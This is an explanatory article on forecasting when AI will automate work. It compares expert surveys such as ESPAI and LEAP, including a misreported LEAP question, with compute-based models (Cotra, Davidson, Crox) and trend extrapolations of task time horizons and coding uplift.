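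Respondents disagree most about FAOL. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, but 15% of respondents gave it no chance and another 15% gave it 60% or more. The fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 show one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they do not split in this way. When a group is divided like this, an average of 50% can mean that about half expect full automation by that year and the other half think it almost impossible, rather than that the typical member is unsure. A government that prepared for the average date could therefore be relying on a forecast that few of the experts had made.

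### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP repeatedly surveys a smaller and more varied group. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

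In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AGI, by LEAP's definition, would exist before 2100, and the year it would arrive if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, but a year of 2047.

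Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 removes the condition:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The column reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts 62.5% at about 2057. For superforecasters, the unconditional chance by 2047 is likewise about 40%.

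The calculation multiplies medians that may come from different experts, because the expert with the median view on whether AGI will arrive may not have the median view on when. The result would be exact if ranking the experts from most to least confident that AGI will arrive also ranked them from earliest to latest expected date. A real panel will not match that pattern exactly, so 2057 could be wrong by several years.

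It is still a better figure than 2050 to compare with ESPAI, whose respondents could answer "never". LEAP's experts put AGI in about 2057, later than the 2042 date that ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI in December 2024. This is surprising because LEAP's AGI is the easier milestone and should arrive well before HLMI. The form of the question does not explain the difference, because LEAP asked for a year, and asking for a year led to earlier dates in ESPAI. The difference may arise because LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers. It may also come from an unusual feature of LEAP's questions.

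### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP leaves it to a majority of the panel to decide whether AGI exists, so its members were in effect forecasting a vote. The institute uses such questions because it wants to score its forecasters later, and a vote provides an answer even though people may still disagree about whether a system counts as AGI after it has appeared. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, adds that the method is useful with stubborn people, because someone who will call AI progress rapid whatever happens can still sensibly forecast what the other experts will say.

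The disadvantage is that an answer now combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. This probably matters little for the 80% figure, because a panel would have decades to notice AGI before 2100. It could affect the date more, because an expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050.

In an earlier wave, the institute misreported the answers to this kind of question. Members had read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Members estimated what percentage of the panel would choose this description as the closest to what the world would be like, and the average estimate was 23%. The institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would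 be closest to the description.

Bouchard (2025) criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, soon after the report appeared. In the discussion that followed, Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the report had confused three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose it.

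An example adapted from titotal shows how much the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that a panel will judge progress to have been rapid. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress had been rapid, and 20% if it had not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

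If the 90% and 20% instead stand for shares of the panel, the expert should again expect an average share of 36%, but the most likely share is 20%, because progress will probably not be rapid. The expert's best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Scoring by squared error rewards reporting the average, and scoring by absolute error rewards reporting the median, which here is 20%. LEAP uses squared errors, so the expert should report 36%, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

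Conversely, an expert with the same view of the panel who correctly predicted a 23% share would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. The published figure could therefore be several times higher than the chance the experts really believed rapid progress had. It could also be about right, if most of them misread the question and gave their own probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this, and the question was three and a half pages long. There is no way to tell from the answers how many others did the same.

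The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the criticism concerned one question out of 18. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, so readers were likely to quote it. titotal proposes asking experts for their own probability first, then adding a question about the panel for scoring. This would remove the ambiguity but make the survey slightly longer.

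Bouchard also objected that even the slow description is far too optimistic for 2030, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The correction does not address this. Someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the question did not exclude sceptics. But presenting such a future as the slowest option may have led respondents to consider the other two more likely.

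### Whether AI researchers can forecast

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and Grace and colleagues note that specialists have often predicted developments in their own fields badly. The experts' disagreement is another reason for doubt, because when their estimates for the same event range from 20 to 200 years away, most must be far off.

The usual defence of combining answers is that a group can be more accurate than its members, because the errors of people who guess too early and too late partly cancel. This is a good reason to prefer a survey to a single expert, but averaging does not remove errors that people share, however many of them reply. The wording effect is one such error. Hundreds of respondents answered each form of the HLMI question, and the averages were still 17 years apart.

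Replacing the researchers with trained forecasters might not improve the estimates. LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave almost the same dates for AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the events of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

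Grace's own defence in the AI Impacts FAQ is more modest. Governments that decide whether to speed up or restrain a technology already act on a guess about its future, even if they never state it. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace still advises treating the results as rough estimates. A change of wording alone can produce an error of at least 17 years in an ESPAI date for HLMI, so the margin of error should be at least that wide.

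## Modelling automation from computing power

A forecaster can calculate a date for full automation from the computing power that companies use to train AI, instead of asking experts for one. The calculation needs three quantities: the training computation that full automation would require, the amount used in the largest training runs today, and the factor by which that amount grows each year.

years to go = log(required amount ÷ present amount) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

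Computing power is counted in arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A raw count understates progress, because better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a company quadruples its operations in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold.

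Researchers can use past training runs to estimate how fast the computing power used to train AI is growing. They have to guess from indirect evidence how much would be needed to train an AI that can do all human work, because nobody has trained one.

### Biological anchors

The earliest guesses were based on the speed of the human brain. The AI Futures Project recounts that Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each arrived at the late 2020s in about 2000. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one.

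Cotra combined six hypotheses, or anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain, and differ in how long each training example lasts. The others start from the size of the human genome, the computation in one human lifetime of learning, and the computation done by all animals during evolution. For the first three, the formula is roughly:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

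Cotra's central value for the first term is 10¹⁶ operations per second. With 22 trillion examples, training would take about 10³¹ operations if each example lasts a minute and about 7 × 10³⁶ if each lasts a year. Cotra called the length of an example the biggest source of uncertainty, since a customer-service call takes minutes but some valuable skills may need feedback over years. The median requirement under these hypotheses ran from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations, depending on the length.

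After adding forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms, the report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and a 15% chance by 2036. Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040, chiefly because it lowered the milestone: automating most AI research now seemed enough to transform the world. Cotra has since become more confident. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

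The 2020 report also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares its assumption that algorithms improve by about 30% a year with a later estimate of 200%, a threefold gain. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. She lowered that figure because progress on a narrow benchmark might not carry over to a transformative system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the component with the least research behind it.

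### Davidson's model

Cotra's method gives a date for one level of AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added the levels below it by making the share of tasks that AI can automate depend on effective compute. The best-guess version has these values:

| Effective compute in the largest training run | Share of cognitive tasks AI can automate |
|---|---|
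| 10³⁰ | 1% |
| 10³² | 20% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% |

Automating all work takes a million times as much effective compute as automating the first 1%.

Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. These conditions are a strict test of whether automation is feasible, but they don't require organisations to have adopted it. Even 100% automation would cover only cognitive tasks, meaning anything done by the brain. These include interpreting the look of a leaking joint when a plumber repairs it, but not the plumber's hand movements.

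Davidson says the evidence for the gap is thin. His best guess for the step from 20% to 100% automation is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude (300 × 300 = 90,000). Another argument extrapolates from brain size. If a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, a tenfold larger one adds about 120. A tenfold larger model might need a hundredfold more training computation, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. But AI has very uneven strengths, so a limited system might automate many tasks long before a general one could do the rest, which would make the gap wider.

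Effective compute grows in the model through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Davidson expected that once investors recognised AI's potential, human effort alone would increase it by about half an order of magnitude per year. At that rate, the last four orders of magnitude would take eight years. In the full model, AI's contribution to research shortens this to about five years.

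The computing requirement affects the speed of the transition more than any other input, and it also changes the date. The model reaches full cognitive automation in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ operations, in 2044 with 10³⁶ and in 2050 with 10³⁹, though Davidson also widened the gap as the requirement rose. Letting systems think for longer in place of some training makes the date about five years earlier, which probably explains why the interactive version of the model gave about 2040. When Davidson drew the inputs at random 10,000 times, the median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method on the same requirements, and 80% of the runs reached full automation by 2070.

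### The 2025 update

In early 2025 John Crox put newer figures into the interactive model, making two main changes. Astral Codex Ten calls this work a thorough report card.

The first change was to the growth rate of effective compute. The original had it growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's measurements suggested about 12-fold, from a fourfold increase in physical computation and a threefold gain from algorithms. This change alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034.

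The second change was to the requirement. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷. The new requirement follows from Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude. If each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same multiple of compute, a system at 2.5% has covered about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The remaining 5.4 lead to about 2.4 × 10³², close to the 2 × 10³² that Crox used. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ was 5,000 times higher. With the old growth rate, the lower requirement moved the date to 2032.

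Together, the two changes moved the forecast about 11 years earlier, to late 2028. This is less than the sum of their separate effects (about 5 and 8 years), because lowering the compute requirement saves less time when compute is growing quickly.

These results help settle a dispute about the late date in Cotra's report. Astral Codex Ten attributes it mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and reports that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In Crox's runs, faster growth alone leaves the date in 2034, so the critic is right that the requirement matters at least as much. However, the lower requirement comes from a judgement about AI's abilities in 2024, so it doesn't prove that Cotra's figure was wrong.

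### The calculation by hand

A reader can check the result without the model. The ratio of 2 × 10³² to 10²⁷ is 200,000, and its base-10 logarithm is 5.30. The base-10 logarithm of 12 is 1.08.

5.30 ÷ 1.08 = 4.9 years

Counting from the end of 2024, this gives late 2029. The same sum for every combination of the old and new inputs gives:

| Requirement | Yearly growth | Years by hand | Date by hand | Date from the model |
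|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 2.5-fold | 22.6 | 2047 | about 2040 |
| 10³⁶ | 12-fold | 8.3 | 2033 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² | 2.5-fold | 13.3 | 2038 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10³² | 12-fold | 4.9 | late 2029 | late 2028 |

The hand calculation assumes constant growth. In the model, growth speeds up as investors respond and as AI contributes to research, which explains why the model's dates are six or seven years earlier in both slow cases. But the model also limits the share of the world's chips that one training run can use. This limit probably explains why the model's date in the second row is later than the one calculated by hand. In the last row, the model's date is a year earlier, and Crox attributes one to two years to research feedback.

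If the true requirement is ten times as high as assumed, the formula gives a date about 0.9 years later (1 ÷ 1.08) at 12-fold growth and 2.5 years later at 2.5-fold growth. The medians in Cotra's report range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, a difference that moves the date by more than 17 years at the slower rate and about six and a half years at the faster one.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that rough estimates can work when each factor is wrong by about two, because errors in different directions partly cancel. A single wildly wrong factor spoils the result, and averaging it with other guesses can hide the problem. The paper's example is the evolution anchor, in which over 90% of the computation took place in nematode worms. Fast growth partly answers this criticism, because even a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by less than three years if 12-fold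 annual growth continues.

### What "2.5% of tasks" means

Crox's figure of 2.5% is an informed guess. The evidence included tests by the research organisation METR, in which late-2024 models matched people who had worked for about four hours on AI research problems. Such tests do not measure a share of tasks, and that share depends on how one counts tasks. As a check, Crox compares spending on AI tools with salary. An AI researcher paid $500,000 a year might well spend $500 a month on these tools, which is 1.2% of salary.

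The 2.5% figure also describes AI research, while the requirement is for the whole economy. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI that had automated 1% of cognitive work would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. At that rate, automating 2.5% would be worth about $1.25 trillion a year. The AI market was then between $10 billion and $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI had automated less than 1% of cognitive work. AI research is probably easier to automate than the average job, so using its share for the whole economy makes the forecast date too early.

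Crox replies that the date changes little for any plausible share. A 1% share in late 2024 gives a requirement of 10³³ and a wait of 5.6 years, while a 10% share gives about 3 × 10³¹ and 4.1 years. This reply addresses errors in the starting share but not errors in the size of the gap, which Crox accepts could be 12 orders of magnitude instead of six.

### Whether computing power buys the last tasks

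At 12-fold annual growth, four orders of magnitude take 3.7 years, so AI would go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in that time, even without speeding up its own research. The AI researchers surveyed in 2018 estimated that the step from 90% to 99% alone would take 25 years. They were considering all paid tasks, including physical ones, but this is still a very large disagreement about how hard the last tasks are.

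Davidson's answer depends on the assumption that the ideas of 2020 would have been sufficient with enough computation, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. If some tasks require a kind of learning that existing methods can't provide at any scale, progress would stop short of 100% until someone invented it, and no growth rate would predict when. The model also has no separate input for data. A job that leaves few written records, or in which mistakes are too dangerous to learn from, could remain impossible to automate even with plentiful computing power.

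Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Cotra's report, but he expected new methods to bring the date forward. Researchers would look for them, and a breakthrough could make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten responds that no such breakthrough had occurred by early 2026 and that performance had mostly kept improving predictably with scale. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points to an exception, in that companies have improved results since 2024 by letting models reason for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits the gain outside narrow fields.

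The exception suggests that training compute no longer measures all of AI's progress, so a forecast based on it alone could predict automation too late. But scaling's success on some tasks so far doesn't show that it will work on the rest. Physical work is an even larger omission. Crox calls the endpoint full economic automation, yet expects robots to be in short supply when AI reaches it and many people to earn their living by doing physical work for AI systems.

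### Limits on spending and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $47 billion in 4.9 years. Crox thought companies could keep up the pace only until about 2030, when each would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. In the update's central scenario, the growth of physical computation therefore slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and algorithmic progress slows from threefold to 2.25-fold.

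This scenario still reaches full automation by the end of 2028, because AI speeds up research in the last year or so. A conservative scenario assumes that AI could automate only 1% of AI research in 2024, that the gap is wider, at eight orders of magnitude, and that growth slows much more. It reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. The aggressive scenario assumes no slowdown and predicts that AI will be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened with less than a month of the year left.

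Electricity sets a firmer limit. Crox estimates that energy supply could start to block larger training runs at about 10²⁹ physical operations, and a shortage of data at about 10³⁰. The requirement of 2 × 10³² is in effective operations, which also count gains from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, one operation in late 2029 will be worth nearly 4,000 operations with 2022 algorithms, so the training run will need about 5 × 10²⁸ physical operations, or half the energy limit.

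A tenfold higher requirement would exceed the limit, because the run would still need about 2 × 10²⁹ physical operations after another 0.9 years of improvements in algorithms. The delay would then be longer than 0.9 years and would depend on how fast companies could build power plants or spread training across several sites. Companies have already begun to spread training this way, so the limit isn't absolute.

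### Growth measured in 2026

Measurements up to November 2026 do not show the slowdown that Crox expected. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ physical operations. The update predicted a little less for a leading model of 2025, about ten times the 3 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4.

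One reason to expect slower growth in training compute is that part of the past increase came from longer training runs, whose duration has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this length around 2027. Unless they then add chips faster, fivefold growth a year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

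The supply of chips is the other reason. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that within a few years their growth could depend much more directly on total production. Speeding up production would be hard because investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

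The table shows how long the 200,000-fold increase would take at each rate. The last three rows combine the 2026 figures with the earlier estimate of threefold algorithmic progress.

| Source of the growth rate | Physical computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original model | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 13.3 |
| 2025 update, starting rate | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 4.9 |
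| 2025 update, central scenario around 2030 | 2.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 5.6-fold | 7.1 |
| Trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 4.5 |
| Trend without longer training runs | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 5.1 |
| Growth in chip sales | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 6.1 |

The column for algorithmic progress is the least certain. Some critics think Epoch AI confused making existing models cheaper with making new ones better when it estimated this rate. If the true gain is 1.5-fold a year, as in the conservative scenario, and physical computation grows fivefold a year, effective compute also grows 7.5-fold a year and the wait is 6.1 years. Either slowdown would add about a year and a half to the 4.5-year wait under the recent trend. Underestimating the compute requirement sixtyfold would add about as much if the recent trend continued.

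## Extrapolating from measured performance at work tasks

A forecaster can also start from what AI systems already do at work and extend the trend. The AI Futures Model combines this with the computing approach. It tracks effective compute and uses a performance trend to estimate how much of it a company needs to build the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model originally relied on one trend, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added trends in how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue the leading AI company earns.

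### Three measures of progress towards AC

METR devised the measure of task length, which it calls the time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the time people needed. A system's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its curve crosses 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine three sets of tests because no single one suited both GPT-2 and the models of 2025. One set has 66 steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

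Horizons have been growing faster than they used to. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's 2026 revision of its tests, puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a large share of spending on computation.

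Nobody knows what horizon AC requires. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the requirement in April 2026 from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he adopted in the same update. Lifland and colleagues concede that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to AC.

The horizon also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tests. The writer had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. AC requires the ability to do these random tasks, so extrapolating from the easily checked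 ones would give too early a date.

Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already track it. Lifland and colleagues relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. They expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. How much revenue a company would earn on reaching AC is a guess. If it were 30 times today's revenue (an invented figure), fivefold annual growth would get there in 25 months. If it were 100 times today's revenue, the same growth would take 34 months.

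Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that a company devotes to serving customers. The trend in revenue is hard to interpret too. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which increased Anthropic's share of the total.

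Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its value at AC is easier to estimate because AC is defined by comparing engineers with AI. Kokotajlo's median is 20x. The full model gives 32x, which Lifland and colleagues think is slightly too high, because AI can complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. Using 32x instead of 20x delays AC by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight because its value at AC is easier to estimate and because they expect its growth to stay closer to a simple exponential, though they accept that time horizon is easier to measure.

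### The uplift calculation

The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution, since engineers who get no help from AI have an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x for the present uplift, 20x at AC, and five months for the doubling time. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

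| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at AC 100x | 6.63 | 33 | May 2029 |

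Lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays AC as much as raising the uplift at AC fivefold. Errors in two inputs can also compound. The forecast date for AC is the end of 2030 with a present uplift of 1.2x and a doubling time of eight months, but May 2027 with a present uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months.

The formula assumes that no part of the work resists automation for long. At an uplift of 2x, engineers need half the time they would need without AI, and at 20x they need a twentieth. If AI did not speed up a tenth of their present work at all, the uplift could never exceed 10x, and the curve would flatten halfway to AC. The full model rules this out by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. Lifland and colleagues find it unrealistic that people would stay better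 at some important coding tasks forever, which is reasonable, but a few tasks that are slow to automate could still hold the uplift down for years.

The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and the forecasters adjust its output using their judgement. Their August medians for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland added time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and gave a 10% chance that AC arrives after October 2070.

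### Evidence on uplift

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but it had increased their time by 19%, an uplift of about 0.84x.

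Those tools are now far out of date. A later METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, and METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the minimum. With that figure, the formula would put AC in about May 2030.

Anthropic's own staff report much higher uplift. In the surveys that Kokotajlo used, it rose from 1.25x with a September 2025 model to 4x in April 2026. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or a doubling time of about two months. But the model in the April survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date when a model that good would have appeared on Anthropic's long-term trend, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled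 on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Kokotajlo grants that the staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this matters little for the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. The arithmetic supports this, since a constant threefold exaggeration of AI's contribution cancels when one survey is divided by the other. The error remains in the estimate of present uplift, however, where a threefold exaggeration moves AC by eight months.

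The argument also depends on the two surveys being comparable, but they reported different kinds of average. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while 4x was a geometric mean. Means tend to exceed the median when a few people report enormous gains. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes a discussion of another Anthropic survey of heavy users, in which the median was 2x and the ordinary mean was over 3x. In that survey, switching from the median to the ordinary mean would have more than doubled AI's apparent contribution (the amount above 1x) without any progress. A geometric mean usually lies between the two, so switching to it would have had a smaller effect. Some of the growth between September and April may therefore come from the change of method.

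METR has been consistently sceptical of these surveys. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the number of people questioned and the framing of the questions, and said that accurate answers are hard to get at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the gains have since grown. In October 2026, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure of a few months before. If 12x is taken at face value as a coding uplift, less than one doubling would remain before AC, or about four months.

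There are good reasons to doubt the figure. It comes largely from informal polls on the company's messaging system, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Outsiders can't determine how accurate the figure is, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. The AI Futures forecasters still make some use of self-reports. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in reported uplift to estimate when an AI could replace a company's human researchers. They got mid-2028, but warned that the reports may be too optimistic.

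OpenAI's public code provides a check that doesn't rely on asking engineers. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each contribution by 41 core programmers would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the programmers' days in the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less, or build differently. They are good evidence that uplift is rising, but not enough to establish whether it is 2x or 4x.

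### Faster-than-exponential growth

The shape of the curve matters far more for time horizons than for uplift. Every doubling takes the same amount of time on an exponential curve, but on a faster-than-exponential curve each doubling takes less time than the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings can fit into a limited time. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1, the horizon becomes infinite after d ÷ (1 − r) months. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

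That formula does not include the present horizon. For this reason, titotal argued in 2025 that faster-than-exponential curves fixed the result, whatever the data, in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project had published that April. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) from three invented starting points. For simplicity, it measures doubling times in months, whereas the current AI Futures Model ties doublings to effective compute.

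| Present horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 16.9 | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 91 months | 36 months |

If AI could manage only one-second tasks today instead of one-hour tasks, the steady curve would give a date almost four years later, as one would expect. The accelerating curve would give a date only nine months later, so titotal's criticism is right about the level of present performance. Evidence about speed still matters, because every figure in the last column would double if the first doubling took eight months instead of four. But the 10% is the most important input, and it is very hard to measure.

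Lifland defends the accelerating curve in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. He argues that AI will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length, and its horizon will then be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. He also thinks later doublings require fewer new skills. An AI has to learn many different things to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but one that can already carry out a hundred-year project has nearly all the planning and error-correction skills it needs for a five-hundred-year one.

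The argument makes eventual acceleration likely, but it doesn't establish when acceleration will begin or how strong it will be. Lifland is uneasy about using past data to set its strength, because his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on that data. He instead estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, and gave some weight to fitting past data. In the original model, faster-than-exponential growth had a 45% probability, exponential growth 45% and slower growth 10%. In the newer model, Lifland gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% probability, with a wide range of possible strengths.

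One of his predictions can be tested. If AI is getting better at long projects in general, the drop in its success rate as tasks get longer should become less steep over time. Lifland said in the interview that this did not seem to be happening yet.

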